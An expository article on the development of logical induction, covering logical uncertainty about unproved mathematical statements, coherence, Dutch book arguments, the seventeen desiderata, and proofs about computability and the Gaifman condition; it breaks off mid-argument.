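# From a list of requirements to a formal criterion: how logical induction was developed

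## The problem: probabilities for statements not yet proved

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and how to revise those probabilities as proofs come in. Five researchers published it in 2016, giving one definition, an algorithm that meets it, and many theorems about anything that meets it. Its development is also a well-documented example of research that began without an agreed statement of the problem. The developers started with a list of properties a good answer should have, found that some of them contradict each other, tested candidate algorithms against the rest, and only late in the process found a single condition from which most of the list follows.

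The work ran from 2013 to 2016. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started it and was soon working with Abram Demski of the University of Southern California, who had been working on the same question. In 2014 the two took it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and Nate Soares contributed over the next two years.

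### The coin and the digit

Someone who knows exactly what program a computer runs may still not know its output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and thinking alone cannot resolve it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the person hasn't done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which the person could resolve just by thinking, since the definition of π already fixes the answer.

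A laptop can quickly compute the 87,653rd digit of π, but not the 10^100th. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the 10^100th digit to show how natural it is to assign probabilities to mathematical facts we don't yet know. Most people asked for that digit would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random. No theorem justified the 1/10 either, because when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run.

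Mathematicians reason this way all the time. Yuan's other example is a large number N that nobody has tested for divisibility. By the prime number theorem, a sensible first guess at the chance that N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Seeing from the last digit that N is odd doubles the chance to 1 in 115. Adding up the digits and finding that 3 does not divide N raises it to about 1 in 77. Each revision is plainly right, even though N has not changed and nobody has observed anything in the outside world.

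It is harder to assign probabilities to famous conjectures. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million, and others cut that bound to 246 within about a year. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much such a bound should raise anyone's confidence in the conjecture. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su used an OpenAI model to lower the bound to 186. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture remains a long way off, and that a structural obstacle, which finer calculation will not remove, stops the method before it reaches 2. So it isn't obvious that the new record should change anyone's confidence much.

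The 2016 paper also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. This claim, made in 1859, bears on how the primes are distributed. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the proof the next day. The hypothesis was already true in 2016, but people had no proof of it. A theory of logical uncertainty is meant to determine how confident they should have been without one.

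### Why probability theory forbids the 1/10

Ordinary probability theory cannot be used to choose a probability for a statement that has not yet been proved, because it does not allow that kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B is true in every case where A is true.

In logic, "A implies B" means only that it is not the case that A is true and B false. There need be no connection of subject between the two. Let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is in fact a 7, then A implies B, and the law gives

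P(1+1=2) ≤ P(the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7).

The left side is 1, so the right side must be 1 too. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "the digit is not a 7" probability 1, so "the digit is a 7" gets 0. Either way, answering 1/10 breaks the law, even though it seems reasonable. A reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of every digit of π as of 1+1=2.

This is the problem of logical omniscience. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the assumption that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and says that almost all formal theories of intelligence make this assumption. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

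An obvious repair is to apply the law only after someone has proved the implication. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something of this kind in 1967, as did Paul Christiano in 2014. This removes the contradiction but also most of the law's guidance. Before anyone has computed the digit, the repaired law allows both 1/10 and 99/100 as the probability of "it is a 7", without ranking 1/10 higher as a useful theory would.

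### Theories, theorems and programs

The argument about the digit applies to far more than digits, and saying how much more takes some logic.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving statements from others. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A theorem of PA is a statement with a finite proof from those axioms. PA refutes a statement if it proves the negation. PA can also express statements about computer programs, because numbers can encode programs, and whenever a program finishes, PA can prove what its output was. Since a program can compute the 10^100th digit of π, PA either proves or refutes "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7". Although the statement fits on one line, settling it by running the program would take far longer than anyone has.

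Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from its axioms. Logicians call these statements independent. The best-known example is the statement that PA is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in 0=1.

That statement has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a program can check ψ(x) for each particular x. (Here ψ(x) says that x does not encode a proof of 0=1.) Statements of this form are called universal. One counterexample refutes a universal statement, but checking any finite number of cases without finding one does not prove it. For example, a single run of a thousand 7s would refute "Nowhere in π do a thousand 7s occur in a row", but a program that has searched a trillion digits without finding such a run has not proved it.

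Two more notions come from computer science. A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops with the right answer, however long that takes. It is computable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n measures the size of the task. With n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2^n, which is not polynomial, is about 10^30. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". In logical induction, n is the number of the day, and a reasoner gets more computing time each day. The nth digit of π takes only polynomial time to compute, so it is within reach on day n. The digit in position 10^n is hard to compute, since the standard methods need roughly 10^n steps or more.

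### What coherence demands

Yuan sets out the laws of probability for logical statements as three conditions. An assignment P is coherent if

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a statement that is trivially true;
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are provably equivalent;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Substituting ⊤ for φ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. The second condition causes the problem. Given the axioms of PA, every theorem is provably equivalent to ⊤, so every theorem gets probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. Every statement PA refutes gets probability 0.

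Coherence allows some doubt. A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and there are stranger models that agree with them on every theorem but can differ on independent statements. Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with a theorem about the coherent assignments that give PA's axioms probability 1. They are exactly the ones obtained by choosing a probability distribution over models and giving each statement the probability that it holds in a model drawn at random. A coherent reasoner can thus give 70% to "PA is consistent", and if it comes to accept that statement, it can discard the models where the statement fails. But the digits of π are the same in every model, so the reasoner can't be uncertain about a digit even before calculating it. Coherence allows doubt only about statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove,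 which rules out the everyday doubt that an afternoon's calculation would remove.

No program can produce a coherent assignment over PA, however much computing power it has. If a program Q did, we could write a second program R that runs Q on the statement "R prints 1" (programs can refer to their own text by a standard trick), then prints 0 if Q returns more than one half and 1 otherwise. R always finishes, so PA proves what it prints. If R prints 0, PA disproves "R prints 1", so coherence requires probability 0, but Q returned more than one half. If R prints 1, PA proves the statement, so coherence requires probability 1, but Q returned one half or less.

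### The argument from bets

The classical argument for obeying the laws of probability rather than dropping them, from Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937), is that a person who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain.

A probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives the statement probability p will buy or sell the ticket for p dollars. Suppose this person prices "the digit is a 7" at 60 cents and "the digit is odd" at 50 cents. The first statement implies the second, so the first ticket should not cost more than the second. A bookmaker can sell the person a ticket on "7" and buy one on "odd", gaining 10 cents before anyone looks at the digit.

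| The digit turns out to be | Bookmaker pays on "7" | Bookmaker collects on "odd" | Bookmaker's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 1, 3, 5 or 9 | nothing | $1 | $1.10 |
| even | nothing | nothing | $0.10 |

A set of bets like this, in which each bet is fair by the person's own prices but together they lose money whatever happens, is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that a person is safe from every Dutch book exactly when their prices obey the laws of probability. The result is attractive because all the laws follow from one simple requirement, avoiding a sure loss.

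The Dutch book argument also yields logical omniscience. Suppose someone sensibly prices a ticket on "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and a bookmaker has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookmaker buys the ticket and gains 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookmaker sells one and keeps the 10 cents. Either gain counts as certain, because the digit cannot consistently be anything else. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990. As Garrabrant and colleagues report it, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker version of the argument, under which a reasoner who is merely short of time would not count as irrational. The 2016 theory provides one by limiting how much computing the bookmaker may do.

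### Turning an informal notion into a definition

People have an informal notion of a sensible degree of belief in an unproved statement. They use it, and often agree about cases, without being able to define it. Formalizing the notion means replacing it with a mathematical definition exact enough to prove theorems about. The standard example of success is computability. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Their approaches were quite different, but the two definitions covered the same functions, and few people have since doubted that they had the right notion.

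Proving things about a definition cannot by itself show that it is the right definition. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool that gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind. Every step is valid, but the mistake is in the statement the tool was asked to prove. The people who verified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked for the same mistake. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, yet the first item on the Lean and Mathlib communities' checklist was whether the formal statement was really the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had vetted that statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

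Those specialists could compare the formal version with the original because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says. Logical uncertainty has no agreed original to compare a theory with. People agree that a distant digit of π has a 1/10 probability of being any given value, but there is no accepted answer for how probable the twin prime conjecture was before and after the bound fell from 246 to 186. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle in the field is that it is "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution".

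Researchers have no accepted solution to compare proposals with, so they rely on requirements that any good solution should meet. A requirement can easily be too weak. For example, a program that assigns probability 1 to the value 0 for every unknown digit of π meets the requirement that the probabilities of the ten possible values add up to 1. Full coherence is too strong a requirement, because no program can meet it.

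## Step one: listing what a good answer must do

Garrabrant and colleagues begin their 2016 paper with seventeen requirements of this kind, which they call desiderata and state in ordinary language. They compiled the published list after finding their criterion, but most of the items are much older. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Computable approximability | A program can produce the successive probabilities. |
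| | Efficiency | The program is fast enough to use in practice. |
| | Decision rationality | The program can concentrate on the statements a decision depends on, and spends no more effort than the decision needs. |
| Beliefs in the limit | Limit coherence | The probabilities settle on values that obey the laws of probability. |
| | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a true "for every x, ψ(x)" approaches certainty as the checked cases come to include every x. |
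| | Non-dogmatism | No statement stays stuck at 0 without a disproof, or at 1 without a proof. |
| | Uniform non-dogmatism | A consistent list of axioms that a program can write out keeps some probability of being true all together, even if the list is infinite. |
| | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the method predicts at least as well as an ideal predictor of sequences. |
| Beliefs at finite times | Approximate coherence | Probabilities respect known logical relations before anyone has settled the statements themselves. |
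| | Learning of statistical patterns | For want of better information, a statement gets the frequency with which similar statements are true. |
| | Calibration | Of the statements at 30%, about 30% are true. |
| | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities exist and roughly obey Bayes' theorem. |
| | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. |
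| Beliefs about itself | Introspection | A reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it. |
| | Self-trust | A reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones. |
| Suppositions and old evidence | Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. |
| | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts that people knew before anyone thought of it. |

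No method can meet all seventeen, because some of them conflict, and the 2016 algorithm meets twelve.

### Where the requirements come from

In 1950, Good asked for a computable method, a requirement that rules out at least one serious proposal. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, worked out what a good probability distribution over logical statements should be like. The distribution they arrived at has many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate it.

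The statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1967 and asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and so covers how to manage that effort as well as what to believe. For example, someone who must decide by noon whether to rely on a conjecture should be able to spend the morning working on it, and stop once the right decision is clear.

Two of the requirements on final beliefs go back to Gaifman (1964), who gave the first formal definition of coherence for logical statements and proposed the inductivity condition now named after him. Under this condition, for example, if π never contains a thousand 7s in a row, belief that it never does should approach 1 as more digits are checked.

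The non-dogmatism requirement comes from how Bayes' theorem updates probabilities. It multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so, as *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* puts it, "no evidence (however strong) can increase a zero prior belief". A reasoner who starts at zero on a true statement can therefore never correct the error. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the logical version of this requirement to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Their version forbids only getting stuck at 0 or 1, since some reasoners can move away from those values.

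A reasoner can avoid dogmatism about every single statement and still rule out a whole theory. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. Suppose a reasoner who starts from pure logic gives each of them probability 1/2 and treats them as independent. The reasoner then gives probability 1/1024 to the first ten all being true, about one in a million to the first twenty, and zero to the whole list, and so is certain that arithmetic is false. Demski first stated the remedy formally in 2012, requiring that the probability that the first n axioms are all true stay above some fixed positive number, however large n becomes. Savage and Hacking had needed something like this in 1967, though they didn't state it, because they wanted reasoners with accurate beliefs about arithmetic in general.

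The ideal predictor in the fifth requirement on final beliefs is the universal semimeasure, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. It combines the predictions of all programs, giving simpler programs more weight. No program can compute it, but it predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error. Universal inductivity requires the reasoner's final probabilities P to dominate the universal semimeasure, which means that for some fixed C > 0, P(σ) ≥ C·M(σ) for every finite sequence σ, where M(σ) is the probability that the universal semimeasure gives to σ.

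The requirements for finite times are the ones a mathematician halfway through a problem would care about. Good proposed a weakened form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Hacking another in 1967. The requirement that each possible value of a far digit of π get a probability of about 10% goes back to Savage. Garrabrant and colleagues date the idea that forecasters should be well calibrated to Pascal or earlier.

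Approximate Bayesianism is only approximate because the usual formula for conditional probability can give impossible values when a reasoner hasn't yet worked out how statements are related. The probability of φ given ψ is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ). Suppose a reasoner has not yet noticed that "φ and ψ" implies ψ, and assigns a probability of 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ. The formula then gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. Good and the philosopher Clark Glymour had both pointed out that a distribution can satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem only if the reasoner is logically omniscient.

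Approximate inexploitability, one of the seventeen items on the list, is the weaker Dutch book condition that Hacking and Eells wanted. The 2016 theory turns this requirement into its single criterion.

The two requirements about self-knowledge, introspection and self-trust, are less secure. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed introspection in 1962, but Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that it is always desirable. People may know things without knowing that they know them, and it isn't clear how many layers of "knows that she knows" to require. Self-trust has roots in David Hilbert's hope, around 1900, that mathematics could be used to justify its own methods. Gödel showed that a formal proof system cannot have strong forms of self-trust. But human mathematicians trust their future reasoning most of the time, which suggests that some weaker form is possible.

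A counterpossible question is about what would follow if something impossible were true. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could give the specific and informative answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic has given only the useless answer that everything would follow, including 1=2. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* made logical uncertainty and decision theory neighbouring topics in MIRI's research agenda, and counterpossible questions involve both. A deterministic program might choose among three actions by working out what would happen if it took each one. It will take only one, so the other two suppositions contradict its own code.

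Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in 1980. Astronomers knew about an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity accounted for it, and physicists still counted the shift as strong support for Einstein's theory. Strict Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow for this, because a perfect Bayesian has every hypothesis in mind from the start and takes each observation into account as it arrives. Real scientists have to invent their hypotheses, sometimes long after the evidence is known. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that a solution to logical omniscience might also help with this problem.

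### What kind of object to look for

The list leaves open what kind of object should meet the requirements. If it is a single function that assigns a probability to every statement, no program can compute a coherent version over Peano arithmetic, and a computable version that never changes would never correct its mistakes.

If a reasoner's beliefs are whatever a function returns when someone asks, there is also no line between knowing something and being able to work it out, because the function may do any amount of calculation before it answers. Nearly everyone knows that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with forty 1s they have to stop and count, and it is unclear whether they knew the answer before counting.

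Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the reasoner to write down her beliefs every day as a finite list of statements, each with a probability. This list is called a belief state, and any statement not on it counts as having probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the lists as columns in a large spreadsheet that has a row for every statement. The reasoner fills in the nth column on day n. If she notices that a sum of 1s is even exactly when the number of 1s is even, she can program a computer to fill in as many of the cells for such sums as time allows that day. If she proves a new bound on the gaps between primes, she can revise her probability for the twin prime conjecture in the next column.

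A slow theorem prover, which "Logical Induction" calls a deductive process, runs alongside the reasoner. Each day it adds to a finite list of established theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to a shared database would also qualify. The prover doesn't estimate whether unproved statements are true. The reasoner learns from the prover's list and should assign high probability to future theorems well before the prover reaches them.

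Under this arrangement, the requirements on the method apply to the belief states, each of which is finite and computable. The requirements on the limit apply to the values that the sequence approaches, which can be fully coherent even though no program can compute them.

This choice has a drawback. A reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement cannot concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture because somebody needs an answer about it, so the framework excludes decision rationality from the start. Other approaches were available. Researchers on numerical methods have built algorithms that give a probabilistic answer to one particular calculation, and others in AI have studied programs that decide what to think about next. Using formal logic also did not mean that MIRI expected real AI systems to work like theorem provers. In comments for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed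 MIRI's research, a MIRI researcher wrote that such systems need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

MIRI's earlier statements of the problem specified different objects. Christiano's 2014 paper, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises, proposed a tractable algorithm. The main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences or correct updating on evidence. In the terms of the 2016 list, Christiano wanted efficiency, approximate coherence and approximate Bayesianism.

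In *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein started instead from the problem that a reasoner who knows a program but not its output has to consider outcomes that are logically impossible. They asked what exactly these impossible possibilities are, and what prior (starting distribution) a reasoner should place over them. A reader objected that a prior can have properties that its computable approximations lack, so researchers should test the whole algorithm as its resources grow. Soares agreed. He treated the requirements on priors as a litmus test for whether an idea was worth looking into, and expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together.

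By early 2016 the group was working on sequences of beliefs and had narrowed its aims to two. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the researchers could make a reasoner that respected logical relations between statements, and one that gave about 10% probability to each possible value of a distant digit of π, but had found it difficult to make one that did both. Both aims concern what a reasoner believes before it has a proof, which a requirement on its final distribution cannot capture.

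### From a wish to a formula

A requirement must be stated formally before it can be used in a proof. Turning approximate coherence into a formula, for example, requires many decisions and loses some of the original meaning.

Let prg be a program that takes a number and returns a number. The claims "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" cannot both be true. A reasoner who realises this should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if running prg on 7 would take a century. Limit coherence does not guarantee this, because a method could give both claims probability 1 for the whole century, correct itself when the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit.

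The hard word to formalize is "realises". It would be far too strong to drop the word and demand that the probabilities of any two exclusive statements add up to at most 1 on every day. Suppose one of the two is ⊤, the trivially true statement, which has probability 1. A statement excludes ⊤ exactly when the axioms refute it, so every refutable statement would need probability 0 on the first day, which would again require logical omniscience. It would be too weak to demand only that each exclusive pair obey the rule eventually, because the method that waits a century already does that.

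The solution in the 2016 paper is to replace the single pair with an endless family of pairs and to test the nth pair on day n. For prg, the requirement is that for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that on every later day n

P_n("prg(n)=0") + P_n("prg(n)=1") ≤ 1 + ε,

where P_n is the belief state on day n. Suppose that running prg on n takes 2^n days. On day 20 the answer for n = 20 is still more than a million days off, yet that is when the test applies. A method that gives both claims 100% until the program finishes scores 2 on every single day, and fails.

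The general version covers any number of claims. If a program can write out each of k lists of statements in polynomial time, and for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of the k statements in nth place is true, then the k probabilities on day n must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows. This must hold however hard it is to find out which statement is true. "Realises" now means "eventually learns the pattern", and only patterns that a program can write out in polynomial time count.

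The choice to test the nth statement on day n makes little difference. Anyone who can quickly write out a list can also quickly write out separate lists of its even-numbered and odd-numbered entries. A method that passes on every list that can be written out quickly must pass on both of these, so it must keep up with the original list at two entries a day. By the same argument, it must keep up at three entries a day, or at n² entries by day n.

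The formula is weaker than the wish about prg(7) because it doesn't limit how long a method may get prg(7) wrong. N can be any size, so a method may give both claims 100% for a million days and still pass. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people may disagree about how well a method has met a requirement if it does so only in the long run.

The same requirement can be formalized in other ways. Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares had published another version earlier in 2016 under the name inductive coherence. It has three conditions. The probability of a contradiction must approach 0. If each statement in a quickly computable list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth statement on day n must converge. If exactly one of three claims is true, the sum of their probabilities must approach 1. Together, these conditions guarantee limit coherence. The later paper also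 has a stronger version, which covers every linear relation between truth values that a program can write down in polynomial time. For example, if exactly three of seven claims are always true, the seven probabilities should eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

### Trivial methods as a check

Once a requirement is exact, an easy way to test whether it is too weak is to look for an obviously bad method that satisfies it.

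One possible requirement is that the probabilities of all theorems, and of no other statements, should converge to 1. A simple method meets this requirement, even though no program can decide in general which statements are theorems. It gives every statement probability 0, searches through all possible proofs one after another, and changes a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. The method never guesses whether an unproven statement is true, so it does nothing to solve the problem of logical uncertainty.

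Keeping every statement at probability 0 until a proof appears violates limit coherence, because of the independent statements. "PA is consistent" and its negation both stay at 0 forever, when their probabilities should add up to 1. Starting every statement at 1/2, and moving it to 1 or 0 when a proof or disproof appears, fixes that pair but not others. If φ, "φ and χ" and "φ and not χ" are all independent, all three stay at 1/2, but the first should equal the sum of the other two.

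Limit coherence takes some work to achieve. Demski's 2012 algorithm achieved it, but limit coherence is not enough, because a method can be coherent in the limit and still be far too late on every statement that anyone cares about. The solution is again to test the nth statement on day n. For any list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, the probability of the nth theorem on day n should approach 1. The method that waits for proofs fails this test whenever the proofs get long quickly enough.

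A method that gives every statement probability 1 passes this test. Requirements about halting, that is, about whether a program ever stops, have the same problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, but a method that always answers "it halts" still meets a requirement to recognise halting programs by day n. The reasoner must therefore also give probabilities near 0, by day n, to refutable statements and to the claim that a program halts when the axioms prove that it never does. Adding this requirement rules out any method that always gives the same answer.

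Even a pair of opposite requirements can be too weak. Suppose a reasoner must trust consistent theories and distrust inconsistent ones, where trusting a theory means expecting that no proof of a contradiction will turn up within any given length. A trivial way to meet both requirements is to assume that every theory is consistent until someone derives a contradiction from it. This method is right about all the consistent theories, and eventually right about the inconsistent ones, because every inconsistent theory has a finite proof of a contradiction. But the shortest such proof may be astronomically long, so the method can take that long to correct itself. Only a time limit excludes it. The reasoner must come to distrust the nth inconsistent theory in a quickly computable list by day n.

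Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a reasoner can cheat. Suppose she has put 80% on ten statements and only seven are true. She can then put 80% on five more statements that she is sure are true. Now twelve of her fifteen are true, which is exactly 80%, so her record is perfect even though her probabilities for the five have become worse. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that calibration alone is "not a very strong property". They want instead a lack of detectable bias, meaning that no efficient rule can pick out in advance an endless series of statements on which the reasoner's probabilities are, on average, too high or too low. If she keeps cheating, she fails this test, because a rule can pick out the statements she is sure of, which are all true but have probabilities of only 80%.

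## Step two: proving which requirements conflict

If a trivial method meets a requirement, the requirement is too weak. Showing that a set of requirements is too strong is harder, because it takes a proof that no method can meet them all. Garrabrant and colleagues report, without proof, that three requirements on their list conflict in this way: computable approximability, limit coherence and Gaifman inductivity. Proving this takes some groundwork on how hard coherence is to compute and on what happens when a reasoner must learn general statements from their instances.

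### How far out of reach coherence is

The program R, which looks up the probability of "R prints 1" and then does the opposite, shows that no program can compute a coherent function P over Peano arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, June 2026) gave a different proof, which also shows how far from computable such a function is. The title refers to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a logic of evidence with a language rich enough for science and probabilities people could work out.

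Their proof uses P to build a completion of PA. A completion is a consistent set of statements that contains all of PA's theorems and, for every statement, either the statement or its negation. Suppose a program computes P, and list all the statements of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. P(φ₁) and P(not φ₁) add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. A second program can compute both to more and more decimal places until one is visibly positive, and keep that statement. Say it keeps φ₁, with probability 0.7. By coherence,

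0.7 = P(φ₁ and φ₂) + P(φ₁ and not φ₂),

so at least one of these parts is positive too. If φ₁ happens to refute φ₂, the parts are 0 and 0.7, and the program keeps "not φ₂". It carries on like this through the whole list, always keeping a combination with positive probability. PA cannot refute any of these combinations, because a coherent P gives 0 to whatever PA refutes. The kept statements therefore form a completion of PA, and a program has written it out.

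Gödel's theorem rules this out. If R were written to look up whether the completion contains "R prints 1" and then do the opposite, the completion would have to contain both that statement and its negation.

A program that produced only lower bounds on P, such as "at least 0.2" and later "at least 0.35", is also impossible. Since P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1, a lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ). The program could therefore close in on every value from both sides and compute P after all.

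The next best thing is a function that is computable in the limit. This means a program can output a series of guesses M₁(φ), M₂(φ), M₃(φ), ... that converge to P(φ), though it gives no bound on how far each guess is from P(φ). Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent functions are computable in the limit, using an observation that the logician Solomon Feferman made in 1960. Suppose we go through the statements in order and accept each one, unless PA together with the statements accepted so far refutes it, in which case we accept its negation. No program can decide in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and revise its choice if it finds one. It revises each choice only finitely often, so the accepted set converges to a completion of PA. The function that gives 1 to everything in the completion and 0 to everything else is coherent.

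That function assigns every statement either 0 or 1, but the goal is to represent uncertainty. An average of two such functions can do that. If one completion contains "PA is consistent" and the other contains its negation, the average assigns that statement 1/2 and is still coherent.

Mercier and colleagues also prove that no coherent function can do better than this in the usual ranking of functions by how hard they are to define. They find the result "wholly unsatisfying". No one knows at any finite stage whether the current guess is close, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run guarantees, but they usually know something about how fast an estimate improves as the sample grows.

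Another response is to restrict the language to statements whose quantifiers have a fixed upper limit, such as "for every x below 1,000", which a program can settle by checking cases. Mercier and colleagues call this draconian, and it would exclude nearly every conjecture that mathematicians care about. One could also let P ignore the logical relations between statements, but that removes the reason for using a logical language. Mercier and colleagues would like something in between, and suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and that A implies B can conclude B. They say they do not yet know how to define a computable function that learns logically.

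Their paper does not cite the 2016 theory, and it treats a reasoner's beliefs as one fixed function. If the beliefs are instead a sequence of states, the theorem applies only to the values that the daily lists approach. Computable approximability requires only that the lists converge to these values, even if the speed is unknown.

The complaint about speed still stands. If a program could name, for every statement and every margin of error, a day after which the probability stays within that margin of its limit, it could also compute the limit, which no program can do. So every method that is coherent in the limit, including the 2016 algorithm, lacks a general guarantee of how close its probabilities are to their limits. But a sequence of probabilities allows further requirements. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent distribution as the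 beliefs a reasoner could reach after thinking forever. It imposes separate conditions on the probabilities the reasoner assigns along the way, such as the test of the nth statement on day n.

### Learning a general statement from its instances

Gaifman's condition solves a problem about induction that has nothing to do with computers. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* illustrates the problem with a reasoner who treats the colour of each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin. After seeing a thousand black ravens, she still gives the next one a 1/2 probability of being black. She gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0, and no number of black ravens will change that.

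A better prior gives the general statement some probability from the start. For example, "all ravens are black" might start at 0.1 and "the first ten ravens are black" at 0.2. After ten black ravens, the general statement has probability 0.1/0.2, or 1/2. As more black ravens are seen, its probability approaches 1 only if the prior probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.1 as n grows. If that prior probability levels off at 0.15 instead, the probability of the general statement never rises above 2/3, even if every raven anyone examines is black.

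The Gaifman condition requires it to fall all the way:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

Hutter and colleagues proved that a distribution learns a general statement from its instances exactly when it satisfies this equation for that statement and assigns it an initial probability above 0.

In the example that stays at 2/3, the missing 1/3 is the probability that there is a non-black raven with no number, which therefore never gets inspected. Something similar can happen in arithmetic, because nonstandard models of PA contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. ψ can hold at 0, 1, 2 and so on and still fail at one of these elements. A coherent reasoner may give some probability to models where this happens, which is how it can doubt that PA is consistent, but the Gaifman condition forbids it from doing so.

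People can easily adopt the Gaifman condition without noticing. In a 1982 paper on probabilities over rich languages, Gaifman and Marc Snir considered only structures whose members are exactly the ordinary numbers, as most people who think about arithmetic would. Mercier and colleagues prove that this assumption implies the condition. In such a structure, "some x satisfies ψ" is true exactly when at least one of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on is true. Its probability must therefore be the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)" as n grows, and the equation for "for every x" follows by negation.

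The condition is far too strong in arithmetic. Suppose P is coherent over PA and satisfies the equation for every ψ, including those that contain their own quantifiers ("for every" or "there is").

PA proves every true statement without quantifiers, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and refutes every false one, so P gives them 1 and 0. Next come statements with one quantifier. If "for every x, ψ(x)" is true, all its instances have probability 1. So does any finite number of them taken together, and the limit is 1. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, so every combination that includes that instance has probability 0, and the limit is 0. Statements that begin "there is an x" follow by negation. P therefore gives the correct value to every statement with one quantifier. The same argument then applies to statements with two quantifiers, then three, and so on, so P gives 1 to every true statement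 of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

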